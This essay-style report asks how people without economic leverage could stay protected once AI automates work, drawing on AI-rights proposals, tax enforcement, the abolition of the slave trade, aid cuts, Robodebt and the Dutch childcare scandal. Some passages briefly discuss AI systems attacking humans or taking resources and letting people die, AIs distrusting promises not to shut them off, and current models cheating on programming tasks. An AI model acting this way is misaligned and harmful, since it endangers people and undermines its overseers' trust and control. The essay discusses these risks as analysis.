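Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose a legal change that would give AI systems a reason to obey the law. They worry about war between people and AI systems with different goals. In their model, each side can attack the other or leave it alone. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000. A peace treaty wouldn't help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

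Their remedy is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI could then sell a vaccine design for computing time, and a court could enforce a bargain of that size. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 trades each side has more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. The proposal would work like the protection that corporations already have, since they too are not human, pursue their own goals and can own things.

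The calculation gives distant trades the same weight as the next one. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just require more trades, but if each trade counts for less than 99.94% of the one before, even an endless series is worth less than 5,000. This may not matter much if the two sides make thousands of trades a day, but it would matter to anyone who expected to win outright within a year.

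Peace is also only one stable outcome of the new game. If either side expects an attack, its best move is still to attack first. Salib and Goldstein think that law helps by showing each side what to expect from the other. They reject the view that law merely reflects deeper interests. A judge is unlikely to ignore a statute just because he thinks a different rule would be wiser, and changing the statute is slow. The best reason to expect political habit to have some force of its own is probably that officials follow existing rules until someone gets them changed.

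Salib and Goldstein, unlike Hanson and Assadi, rely on people having something to sell. They think this might remain true for a long time, even if AI were better at everything. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour will pay an accountant $300 for a tax return that she could do herself in half an hour, because that half hour is worth $500 to her. An AI short of computer chips might likewise pay people to look after its machines. But if it were short of energy, which people need to stay alive, it would do better to take the energy and let them die. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails once people have nothing to offer.

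Their model therefore gives little reason to expect protection for someone who already has nothing to sell. Salib and Goldstein doubt that AI systems would believe a bare promise not to switch them off, since keeping it would burden people and bring them nothing in return. A benefit payment to a person who will never work looks much the same to the payer. Salib and Goldstein observe that American courts enforce the contracts of foreign companies and immigrants who cannot vote, and that few governments tax such groups into ruin. But they attribute the limits on taxation to the profitable trade that ruinous taxes would destroy. That trade gives these groups leverage even though they cannot vote.

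### How taxpayers enforce taxes on one another

A different argument concerns payments to people who have no leverage. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point out that nearly every developed country makes large transfers to groups whose work the market values little, including disabled and elderly people. They attribute the continued transfers to tax enforcement. If one rich citizen cheats on his taxes, the others' taxes pay for the courts and officials who make him pay. The others keep paying because the same thing would happen to them if they stopped, so none of them has to fear the recipients for the transfers to continue.

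An example shows when this works. Suppose each owner pays 10 a year in tax for the support of people without property. An owner who cheats pays nothing this year, but from next year the others fine him, refuse his contracts and leave his property undefended, which costs him 60 every year. Let w be the weight he gives to next year compared with this one, so that a loss of 60 next year feels like a loss of 60w now. Paying for ever costs him

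10 + 10w + 10w² + … = 10/(1 − w),

and cheating costs him

0 + 60w + 60w² + … = 60w/(1 − w).

Paying costs no more than the alternative when 10 ≤ 60w, that is, when next year counts at least one sixth as much as this year.

| Weight on next year (w) | Total cost of paying | Total cost of cheating | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 540 | Pay |
| 0.5 | 20 | 60 | Pay |
| 1/6 | 12 | 12 | Either |
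| 0.1 | 11.1 | 6.7 | Cheat |

The arrangement looks sturdy, because most people value next year at far more than 0.17 of this year. The owners also need a reason to punish the cheat, since punishing takes effort. Suppose each owner loses another 5 in the year of the punishment, and the owners treat anyone who refuses to help as a cheat too. A refuser could then save 15 now but would lose 60 in every later year. For the arrangement to hold, the owners would have to value next year at about 0.23 of this year instead of 0.17, which is still a low requirement.

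The size of the penalty matters more. If owners could cut their later losses from 60 to 20 by moving abroad, they would pay only if they valued next year at least half as much as this year. If they could cut those losses to 10 or less, no owner who discounted the future at all would pay. Trammell and Patel expect moving capital to become easier. At an interest rate of 5%, an investor who puts all new money into the lower-tax of two countries needs about a decade to hold twice as much there as in the other. At 100%, which they use to illustrate very fast growth, it takes a year. Owners could also put robot factories in places without skilled workers, so a government would lose one of its main ways to attract investment.

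Each owner could instead pay the 10 into a fund that hires judges and guards to protect the owners from thieves and from one another, and gives the poor nothing. An owner who stops paying would save 10 now but lose the fund's protection, which would cost him 60 every later year. The sums are the same as before, so the threshold is still one sixth, and the rich would enforce this arrangement on one another just as reliably as the generous one. The example shows that protection for people without leverage can last, but it gives no reason to expect that arrangement rather than one that protects only the owners.

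Defenders of the view can answer that rich countries already have the generous arrangement. An owner who stopped paying alone would be punished, so ending it requires most owners to change course together, and people tend to keep doing what they expect others to do. This gives the arrangement some stability, especially over a few years. But a legislature exists to let people change course together. If it votes to halve Universal Credit, every taxpayer can legally pay less from the same day, and enforcement against tax evasion does nothing to prevent it.

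Trammell and Ho recognize the weakness. They describe an extreme case, the "philanthropic equilibrium", in which robot owners cooperate with one another only if each makes a yearly gift to everyone else. This arrangement could last without any law or vote, but it could also collapse after a shock or if the owners renegotiated together. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it, and they mention it to explain why people want a firmer guarantee, such as giving citizens some control over the capital itself.

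Grace's account of law suggests that such a renegotiation would be easiest if a clear line separated the victims from everyone else. The change would then look like a special case, so owners would worry less about setting a precedent. A line between people who own shares and people who live on state payments would be about as clear as any. It is less clear today because well-paid workers can lose their jobs and need the same payments. But automation could replace those workers, and there would then be fewer people who earn well and still have a reason to care about the payments.

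### The dispute over *Capital in the 22nd Century*

All these arguments assume that the strong will keep recognizing property and law in some form. People argued publicly about that assumption in the winter of 2025–26, after the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published their essay on wealth after full automation.

Trammell and Patel argue that piling up capital has not made inequality grow without limit because capital has needed workers to use it. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so extra machines have tended to lower the return on capital and raise wages. Robots that can do all the work would end this. Almost all income would go to the owners of capital, and in time almost everything would belong to the people who were richest at the start and saved the most, or to their heirs. Even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same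 return, they think the Gini coefficient for income (0 if all incomes are equal, 1 if one person gets everything) might settle at about 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. They recommend a steep, progressive tax on capital, coordinated among countries so that owners can't avoid it by moving.

Several critics thought the essay assumed far too much. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, compared asserting legal title against a superintelligence to waving a claim of ownership written in crayon at the sea. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, said that property had not historically survived changes on this scale. Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, saw faith in shareholdings as a fallback comfort for people who no longer believed their work would always be valuable. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz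 accepted that the conclusion followed from the premises but objected to the unstated ones, including that people would remain in control and keep owning most of the capital, and that someone would respect claims of unlimited size.

Yudkowsky's objection is about AI that nobody controls, and if he is right, the claimant and the billionaire face the same danger. The other objections also apply if AI obeys its owners. In that case, whoever controls the AI could decide whether to honor anyone else's shares.

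Patel replied to some of this in the first post of a series called *Classical Liberal AGI*. The post argues that people will enter the age of AGI owning the computers, factories and power supplies. AI systems that leased these under ordinary contracts would grow faster than systems that tried to build everything alone in a desert, so they would benefit from keeping the law as long as it was not too burdensome. Patel also notes that old institutions have adapted to great changes. The American government still governs Apple, though the people who wrote laws in 1780 had no idea of such a company. And someone on a six-figure salary in the United States gives up about a fifth of it to support the old, mostly because paying is easier than emigrating or becoming an outlaw. AI systems might pay taxes to support people for the same reason.

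A reader replied to Patel that the Apple example proves little, because governments and companies have always needed human workers. The reader could think of hardly any group that had kept its political power after losing all its economic power, and cited the European aristocracy as one that lost both. This is a fair challenge to the claim that ordinary people would stay in charge, but a weaker one to the claim that they would stay safe. The Indian royal houses that Assadi mentions kept their lands long after they lost their independence to the British. But those houses had not lost all their power, since they still owned land and many governed their own states under British supervision.

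Trammell and Patel also address the worry that democracy needs useful workers. They argue that power may come from being needed for production or from being "sufficient for destruction", and that AI might spread the ability to destroy even as it takes away jobs. They think a society could, with some imagination, give its members enough destructive power to demand a say but not enough to wreck the world. Kulveit expected people's share of usable force to shrink along with their share of capital. Whoever is right, Trammell and Patel's reply requires them to give up the claim that law can last without leverage, because it relies on giving people a new kind of leverage.

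Some reply, relying more on habit, that companies already train their models to obey written rules, including rules to respect the law. If that training worked on much stronger systems, today's owners and governments would remain in place in the new economy by default, since anyone who wanted to change the rules would have to get past staff, shareholders and regulators. Critics answer that current models still cheat on programming tasks despite their instructions, and that a company's leaders could change the rules once they no longer needed the staff's consent.

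Mowshowitz noticed that the essay calls for future property rights to be respected and for property to be taxed heavily. These are compatible, because a tax under a general law need not frighten owners as a seizure would. But if owners keep their titles and the government loses the power to tax them, the claimant will have no income even though law has outlasted the change.

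## The view that moral conviction and abundance will protect people

If the government could no longer tax the owners of AI, a person on Universal Credit would have to live on whatever other people chose to give. Some philosophers and writers find this less alarming than it sounds. They argue that people already look after many others who can give them nothing in return, because they think it right, and that a much richer society could do so at very little cost. Hardly anyone denies that people have such convictions, but some doubt that people keep acting on them when they feel threatened, or when each of them could leave the giving to somebody else.

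### How concern for strangers grows and shrinks

The philosopher Peter Singer gave a hopeful account of moral history in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). Singer thinks altruism began as an evolved tendency to help relatives and members of one's own group. But people who live in groups also have to justify what they do, and "it benefits me" persuades nobody else, so they have to give reasons that an impartial member of the group could accept. Someone who admits that his own interests count for no more than his neighbor's will find it hard to explain why his neighbor's should count for more than a foreigner's. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, because people who step onto it cannot decide in advance how far they will go. Over time the circle of concern has widened from the family and tribe to the nation and then to humanity, and Singer argues that it should include animals too.

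This account doesn't require the people inside the circle to be strong, so it could protect even the helpless creatures Hume imagined. But it is better at explaining why a consistent thinker ought to care about strangers than at explaining when people actually help them. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, a historian of abolition discusses people who learned about the Atlantic slave trade, were horrified, and did nothing. The historian thinks this gap between holding a value and feeling compelled to act on it is an ordinary part of moral life.

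In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosophers Buchanan and Powell try to explain the timing by analogy with water fleas. Some species of water flea grow spines and helmets, but only if they detect chemical traces of predators while developing. The armor slows them down and uses energy, so it is worth having only where there are predators. Buchanan and Powell think hostility to outsiders develops in a similar way. It grows where people meet signs of danger from other groups, such as disease, violence or competition for scarce food, and weakens where those signs are absent. A prehistoric group that shared its food with strangers might have starved, but one that attacked every stranger would have lost trade, marriages and allies, so evolution would have favored people who could adjust their hostility to the danger.

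Buchanan and Powell call concern for outsiders a luxury good, meaning that it becomes common and stable only in very favorable conditions. Better farming and the division of labor produced a surplus, so sharing required less sacrifice. Medicine made contact with strangers less dangerous, and markets gave people a reason to deal with them peacefully. These conditions allow wider concern to develop but do not guarantee it. British abolitionists also needed printing presses, a public that could read, and a government that took some account of public opinion.

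Part of their evidence is an experiment by Joseph Henrich and colleagues. A player divides a sum of money with a stranger, who can reject the offer and leave both with nothing. People from societies with developed markets made much fairer offers than people from societies without them. The pattern was similar when Henrich's team ran a version in which the stranger had to accept any offer, so fear of rejection may not be the only reason for the fairer offers. The stranger in that version is closer to the position of the powerless, although the sums were small and the players knew that researchers were watching.

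The same theory predicts that concern will shrink if danger returns, or if enough people believe it has. Leaders who would gain from such a belief can spread it. Buchanan and Powell describe a manual that instructed schoolteachers in Nazi Germany to teach children the Golden Rule, and to make clear that it applied only to "racial comrades".

On this theory, an AI owner who was immensely rich and perfectly safe would have little reason to be hostile to the poor. But companies and countries competing over AI could feel threatened however rich they became. Owners might also fear a large population that lived on state payments and could vote to raise them. So wealth helps mainly if the people in control feel secure. The theory is also hard to test, because almost any loss of concern can be explained by an imagined threat. To rule that out, researchers would have to measure what people feared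 before they turned on outsiders.

### What Britain gave up to end the slave trade

Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is the leading example of a country paying heavily for a moral cause. Between 1791 and 1805 British ships carried 52% of the enslaved people taken across the Atlantic, and by 1805 British colonies were producing 55% of the world's sugar. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, and Britain then spent sixty years trying to make other countries stop. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimate that this cost about 1.8% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867, most of it in lost trade. About 5,000 British people also died, mainly of disease. For comparison, rich countries gave an average of 0.23% of national income between 1975 and 1996 in foreign aid that did not have to be spent on the donor's own goods.

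Many Britons knew that abolition would cost them money. In 1789, 769 cutlers from Sheffield petitioned for it although they expected to lose exports to Africa. When Parliament voted in 1833 to free the slaves in British colonies, it also voted to give slave owners £20 million in compensation, which officials expected to raise taxes by 4% for ten years. Most abolitionists objected, but Parliament was full of wealthy men who did not want to set a precedent against private property. Assadi expects the fear of precedent to protect the weak, but in this case it benefited the slave owners.

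How much the British navy achieved is debatable. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), anti-slavery patrols took up more than 14% of the fleet at their peak, captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, but reduced the trade only modestly. A Brazilian law of 1850 reduced it far more. Kaufmann and Pape give Britain much of the credit for that law, because British warships had entered Brazilian harbors that summer and burned slave ships. They conclude that direct British efforts ended about 80% of the trade.

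Kaufmann and Pape argue that the campaign grew out of its supporters' wish to reform their own country. Most Britons had long thought slavery wrong, but no sizable group demanded action before the 1780s. Protestant Dissenters, who belonged to churches outside the Church of England, formed the movement's core. They believed that God would punish England for its sins, and they associated slavery with the aristocrats and bishops who also kept Dissenters out of universities and public offices. Kaufmann and Pape doubt that concern for foreigners alone would ever persuade a society to bear the costs of such a campaign.

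Dissenters were never a majority, so they needed politicians who wanted something from them. In 1791 and 1792 about 390,000 people signed petitions against the slave trade, more than had voted for the Parliament that received them. Conservatives saw abolition as a way to appear responsive without giving up power at home. After the reform of 1832 Dissenters made up about 21% of voters, while the gap between the two main parties in the elections from 1835 to 1857 ranged from 4 to 16 percentage points. Either party could lose office by offending them. Kaufmann and Pape call this a "saintly logroll" because politicians supported the moral cause to stay in power, although the activists had no other votes to trade. In 1841 a government proposed lower duties on foreign sugar, much of which slaves had grown. Thirty-three of its own members of Parliament deserted it, and it fell. Five years later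 Parliament equalized the duties anyway, and slave exports from West Africa rose to more than 78,000 people a year.

This history counts against the claim that societies protect only people who can bargain. Enslaved people had some means of resistance, and the Jamaican revolt of 1831 mattered partly because the planters' brutal response disgusted the British public. But they could not vote in Britain, and most Britons could buy elsewhere anything they withheld. Their British supporters could threaten governments, though, and conviction had its greatest effect when it was backed by votes. If a few people controlled both the economy and the army, they might ignore a petition with a million signatures, and protection would then depend on their own convictions. Britain is also a single case, and Kaufmann and Pape could find no other that clearly matched it.

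### Small gifts from vast fortunes

In January 2026, the writer Scott Alexander argued that the slave trade was expensive to end, whereas looking after people in a very rich economy might cost almost nothing. His half-joking Astral Codex Ten post, *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, was for well-off people in Silicon Valley who feared ending up in a "permanent underclass". If a few people did end up owning the universe, he wrote, the worst these readers could expect was a habitable moon in a galaxy owned by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth.

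Alexander gave a plainer version in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*. Suppose the economy grows a hundredfold. Giving everyone what they have now would then take 1% of the new total. If the economy grew a millionfold, it would take 0.0001%. Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government, so Alexander expects people to redistribute enough.

The 25% is weak evidence of goodwill, because governments collect it by law and its recipients can vote. The 2% is better evidence, although much of it goes to churches, universities and hospitals. Many of the people who needed help would also live in different countries from the owners of AI, and rich countries' total foreign aid averaged only 0.33% of national income between 1975 and 1996, which is below Alexander's 1%. Even so, 0.33% of an economy a hundred times the size of today's would equal a third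 of today's output. Alexander is probably right that the cost would not be the obstacle, unless land, energy or other necessities became much more expensive.

Abundance might come too late for some people. Alexander accepts that those who lose their jobs early could have a very bad time, perhaps for longer than their savings last. The claimant has no savings. Alexander also treats coups and rule by a tiny group as serious dangers, though more to freedom and democracy than to anyone's income. In an earlier essay, Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, he accepts the reasoning behind the intelligence curse but puts some of his hope in voters, who might lose patience with immortal, unemployed plutocrats and tax them. This part of his case relies on voters' leverage rather than on generosity.

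*AI 2040*, AI Futures Project's detailed plan for delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), has an epilogue that describes a similar future in which people are rich but very unequal. People receive claims on resources in space and may sell them, so those who were rich before AGI end up permanently owning much more than everyone else. The poorest would still be rich by today's standards, but critics reply that the gap could matter a great deal. If energy and computing power could extend life, a person with a thousandth of someone else's resources might live about a thousandth as long. They add that rich countries have ended mass famine, yet people there still die because they are homeless or cannot get a drug that exists.

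The point about lifespans is speculative, but the one about medicine is not. New wealth creates new things that people can die without, and an income fixed at its 2026 level would not buy them. An owner who gave everybody food and housing but withheld a cheap cure would still be abandoning people, and moral conviction would have failed to protect them. The critics also worry about the period before AGI arrives, when people who expect the distribution of wealth to freeze have a reason to take what they can and to resist safety measures that might delay their gains.

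Like the critics of Trammell and Patel, *On Owning Galaxies* doubts that property rights would survive. If they did not, the people who made today's pledges would have no fortunes to give from.

### Why shared goodwill can fail

Rich people could all want the poor to be looked after and still give nothing. Suppose 1,000 people own almost everything, and each values a dollar for the poor as much as one cent for himself. Nobody gives alone, because a dollar given away is worth only a cent to the giver. But if all of them give a dollar, the poor receive $1,000, which is worth $10 to each giver, or $9 more than he gave.

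Each would do even better by letting the others pay. If 999 people give and one does not, that person gets $9.99 worth of satisfaction for free, 99 cents more than he would gain by giving. If all 1,000 reason this way, the poor get nothing. Forethought, a group that studies how AI could affect the long-term future, calls something that many people want for moral reasons a "moral public good" in its report *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026). The report credits the economist Milton Friedman with the idea and the AI researcher Paul Christiano with the name.

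The number of givers makes a large difference:

| Number of rich people | Poor receive if each gives $1 | Worth to each giver | Gain or loss to each giver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $0.01 | −$0.99 |
| 50 | $50 | $0.50 | −$0.50 |
| 100 | $100 | $1.00 | $0 |
| 1,000 | $1,000 | $10.00 | +$9.00 |

If there were fewer than 100 rich people, even a perfectly enforced agreement to give would leave each of them worse off by their own standards, so they would have no reason to make one. Concentrated wealth could therefore stop people from giving even if nobody became less kind.

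This result depends on what rich people want. In the example they always have a better use for their own dollar. Forethought also considers people whose personal wants run out. A single ruler of this kind might satisfy his own wants and spend the rest on others, while thousands of people with smaller fortunes would each have to satisfy their own wants first and might give less in total. Many people today seem to give away a fairly fixed share of their income, whatever good it does. If they kept doing so, total giving would not depend on the number of owners and would grow along with fortunes, as Alexander expects.

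Where free-riding is the problem, the owners could sign a contract to give only if everyone else does, but one stubborn person could block it. They could instead require 900 signatures out of 1,000. The person who signed 900th would pay $1 and gain $8 overall, since $900 for the poor is worth $9 to him. If 900 others had already signed, he would pay $1 for almost no benefit. He should sign only if the chance that his signature is decisive seems at least about an eighth of the chance that 900 others will sign without him, which is unlikely in a large group.

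Taxation avoids the problem by making everybody pay, which is one reason rich people might choose to bind one another to it. Forethought considers taxation the best method available. It is less hopeful about social pressure, which it expects to work only in communities of up to a few thousand people. But the owners of an automated economy might be a community of about that size, and many would know one another. They might give generously if their friends admired them for it.

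They would also have to agree on what to give to. Forethought warns that people could pool their money for nature reserves or for punishing wrongdoers excessively. Someone who cares a hundred times more about his own country than about the world would rather pool his money with his compatriots, which would leave out everyone abroad.

### Foreign patients and farmed animals

People who depend on another country's aid have had little besides the donors' moral conviction to protect them. They cannot vote in the donor country, and they usually have no legal right to the money. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump ordered a pause in US foreign aid, which had made up about 1% of federal spending. In March, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government was cancelling 83% of the programs at USAID, then the main American aid agency.

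In the medical journal *The Lancet*, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025) projected that the cuts could cause about 14 million additional deaths by 2030 (range about 8.5 million to 19.7 million), including 4.5 million among children under five. They first compared death rates in 133 countries and territories from 2001 to 2021, adjusting for factors such as income and health care. High levels of USAID funding were associated with death rates about 15% lower overall and 32% lower among young children. They then simulated deaths through 2030 with the funding and with most of it removed.

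The method has two main weaknesses. Places that received a lot of American money may also have had other donors or better health ministries, and statistical adjustment can only partly separate their effects from that of American money. The projection also leaves out money that others might provide. Nigeria's parliament, for instance, approved an extra $200 million for health within weeks of the freeze. The death toll could therefore be well below 14 million, though still enormous.

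Nobody can yet check a projection that runs to 2030, and the countries most affected record many deaths late or not at all. But in April 2025 Save the Children reported that five children and three adults with cholera had died in South Sudan on a long walk to treatment, after the cuts closed nearer clinics. In December 2025 the Gates Foundation, also using a model, estimated that deaths of children under five would rise that year from 4.6 million to 4.8 million, the first increase this century, and linked the rise to falling aid.

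Moral conviction did save some foreign aid in July 2025, when senators removed a $400 million cut to PEPFAR, the American HIV program, from a package of spending cuts. PEPFAR had begun under George W. Bush with strong backing from religious conservatives, and it still had supporters in the president's party. Patients abroad, like enslaved people two centuries earlier, did best when they had the support of voters and politicians whom the government needed.

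The cuts are a problem for the argument from abundance. The United States was richer than it had ever been, and the cuts saved very little relative to its wealth. Buchanan and Powell could answer that people's beliefs matter more than the facts, and surveys by the health research group KFF have found that Americans on average think foreign aid takes about a quarter of the federal budget. But a protection is not very secure if it depends on voters knowing how little it costs them. The aid had lasted for decades, and the government stopped much of it within weeks. The British claimant is safer than the patients were because she can vote and appeal, and without those protections her benefit could end as abruptly.

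Farmed animals are a harsher test, since they can neither vote nor organize and nobody expects to benefit from their goodwill. Buchanan and Powell find progress in the treatment of animals especially encouraging because all the pressure for it has come from humans. The European Union, for example, banned the barren battery cage for hens from 2012. But people now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens, and countries have generally eaten more meat as they have grown richer. Greater wealth has made it easier both to treat animals well and to raise them in enormous numbers. Few people think of a chicken as an equal, so this is weak evidence about how the rich would treat human beings. It does show that people who sincerely dislike cruelty, and could easily afford to avoid it, may keep paying for it when it happens out of sight and makes their food slightly cheaper.

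## The view that institutions already fail the powerless

The arguments so far rest on the assumption that rich democracies now protect poor people and minorities fairly well, and they differ over what would sustain that protection. Some researchers who study welfare offices reject the assumption. They think governments already treat people without power in ways other citizens would never put up with, and that computers have made this treatment cheaper and harder to see. If they are right, preserving today's institutions as AI arrives would not be enough to protect the claimant on Universal Credit.

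### Tools tried on people who cannot fight back

In *Automating Inequality*, the political scientist Virginia Eubanks examines three American systems, which decided applications for benefits in Indiana, ranked homeless people in Los Angeles for housing, and scored families near Pittsburgh for the risk of child abuse. Indiana turned down a million applications for health care, food stamps and cash in three years, and its new computer system treated any mistake as a "failure to cooperate". That total includes people who did not qualify, so it doesn't show how many refusals were wrong, but some clearly were. In the fall of 2008 Omega Young missed an appointment to renew her public health insurance because she had ovarian cancer. She called the office to say she was in the hospital, but the state still cut her off for failure to cooperate. Eubanks told NPR that Young then lost her food stamps,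 her medication and her free transport to the doctor. Young died on March 1, 2009, and her appeal succeeded the next day.

Eubanks had a similar problem with a very different result. In the book's introduction, which the Milwaukee Independent printed, she describes how her insurer refused to cover a surgery bill of more than $62,000 after four men beat up her partner. She suspected that a fraud-detection algorithm had flagged them, but she never found out. She knew how such systems worked and could spend hours on the phone. She also had an employer, which people on welfare usually don't, and its personnel office got the insurance restored within days of her asking for help. Sorting out the remaining bills still took a year.

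Eubanks argues that governments test their most sweeping tools in "low rights environments", places where few people expect officials to answer for what they do. A young mother on welfare told her in 2000 that poor women were the test subjects and that people like Eubanks were next. By the time of her interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Eubanks thought the tools' designers had begun to target middle-class entitlements.

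The lawyer Philip Alston (2019) made much the same argument about many countries in his report to the United Nations, *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights*. He wrote that because welfare recipients are relatively powerless, governments impose conditions and intrusions on them that better-off people would never accept. He also thought that governments often exaggerate fraud, and often cut budgets and toughen penalties while computerizing. In Ontario, auditors counted 1,132 cases of error in eligibility and payments, involving about 140 million Canadian dollars, and caseworkers resorted to tricking the software to get people fair treatment. Alston also criticized Universal Credit because its online portal could leave claimants unsure what the department had decided, which made it harder to appeal.

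Neither work shows that automated systems are always used on poor people first. Banks were scoring middle-class borrowers long before Indiana bought its system, and Eubanks chose her three cases because they were instructive rather than typical. There is stronger evidence that poor people get harsher terms. In 2016, for example, Australia's parliament removed the six-year limit on recovering welfare debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended restoring it because it saw no reason to treat people who had received benefits differently from other debtors.

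### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, known as Robodebt, to claim back benefits it believed it had overpaid. Australians on benefits report their income every two weeks, and their payment depends on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office's records showed only what they had earned over a longer period, often a year. The scheme divided that total evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as the person's actual income for each fortnight.

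Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, then loses her job and claims a benefit for the second half. To keep the sums simple, say the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, she can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any of it, and each dollar above that reduces it by 50 cents. She truthfully reports no income for 13 fortnights and receives A$6,500. Her earnings for the year are A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight.

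| | Income per fortnight while on benefit | Benefit due per fortnight | Benefit due over 13 fortnights | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | A$0 | A$500 | A$6,500 | A$0 |
| After averaging | A$1,000 | A$50 | A$650 | A$5,850 |

She owes nothing, but she gets a bill for A$5,850. To disprove it, she has to find old payslips, perhaps from an employer that has since closed. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same every fortnight. Officials had used it before, but rarely, and usually with the person's agreement and other evidence that the result was accurate. According to the Australian Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* by the Royal Commission, the department behind the scheme had compared averaged debts with debts its staff calculated by hand in 2014, and just over 95% of them differed.

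The government claimed A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people (Mortgage Business). It collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people (The New Daily, 2023). A Melbourne mother said the benefits agency had taken A$11,500 from her bank account without warning (*'Grossly disappointing'*, Michael West Media, 2026). *Revealed* (Canberra Daily, 2026) links the scheme to suicides.

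Late in 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the law. In January 2015 a senior official in the Department of Social Services, which made benefits policy, argued strongly against the plan. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits and wanted the scheme, neither dropped the plan nor got the law changed. Its officials removed words such as "averaging" and "smoothing" from the brief for the minister. The proposal that reached a Cabinet committee in March said the way the department assessed income would not change.

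People who challenged their debts often won, but the government kept sending letters to everyone else. From 2016, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard appeals against government decisions, began to rule against averaging. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, made the first of his five such rulings in March 2017. The Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, an interview with a later minister, puts the number of cases at 424. According to the University of Sydney (2023), Carney spoke of 220 rulings and said they changed little because the tribunal's first level sat in private and the government never appealed to the second, where a defeat would have become public.

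Others also raised concerns. In July 2017 a tax official told the department to stop using the tax office's data unless it could give an assurance about how it was using the data. The same month a barrister told a legal conference that averaging was unlawful, and a government lawyer in the audience passed a summary to the head of the department, as The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* recounts. In August 2018 an outside law firm reached the same conclusion in draft advice. According to The Canberra Times, nobody finalised the draft or acted on it.

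A lawsuit by Deanna Amato ended the averaging in November 2019. The government had already cancelled her debt, which might have kept the case from reaching a judge, but it refused to pay interest on the money it had taken, so the lawsuit went ahead. In 2020 the government settled a class action for A$1.2 billion, most of it refunds and cancelled debts. APRA (2024), Australia's banking regulator, notes that the government reduced every debt based on averaging to zero and that the prime minister, Scott Morrison, apologized. In September 2025 a different government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

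The Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that ministers had attacked people who complained in early 2017, when it was already apparent that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal. It also found that fraud in the welfare system was tiny, though ministers had given the public a different impression for years. In March 2026 the NACC (2026), Australia's national anti-corruption commission, found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled another department during preparation of the Cabinet submission, and the other had misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The NACC cleared four other people, including Morrison, and referred nobody for criminal charges.

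Robodebt is close to a direct test of whether Australia's institutions reliably protected the powerless. The government expected to save money by breaking the law, and it went ahead for more than four years despite warnings from its own lawyers. The scheme did not need advanced AI. The mistake was a simple division, and most of the harm came from people who had decided not to check the answer.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

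The Dutch state pays many parents part of their childcare costs in advance and reclaims the money if they turn out not to qualify. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials examined those with the highest scores. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model had used whether an applicant was Dutch as a risk indicator, and called the practice unlawful and discriminatory. Foreigners did need a right of residence to qualify, but the tax authority could have checked that without treating them all as a higher risk.

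No parent lost money because of a high score alone. Investigators also treated all parents who used a suspect childcare agency as possible fraudsters, and officials enforced the rules extremely strictly. A parent who had received €12,000 but couldn't prove she had paid €500 of her own share could have to repay the full €12,000. Officials refused payment plans to many people they considered deliberate cheats, so the debts quickly became unmanageable. For years, until October 2019, the highest administrative court accepted the view that the law required full repayment.

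The Dutch government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Many families went into debt, and some became poor. The cabinet resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary inquiry but stayed on as caretaker. Prime Minister Mark Rutte won the election two months later and led the next government. The state offered each wronged family at least €30,000 and set up a slower process for people who had lost more. Far more parents applied than it had planned for, and at the start of 2026 it was still processing the larger claims.

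This case supports the critics more strongly than Robodebt, because the injustice fell along group lines and the courts helped enforce it. It is weaker evidence about automation, because the scoring model helped decide whom officials looked at, but judges and officials applied the repayment rule themselves. That rule would have ruined families even if officials had chosen them at random.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

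Amsterdam knew about these failures when it began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019. Caseworkers were choosing which welfare applications to send to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit people's homes, and more than half of the investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped the model would improve these choices. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

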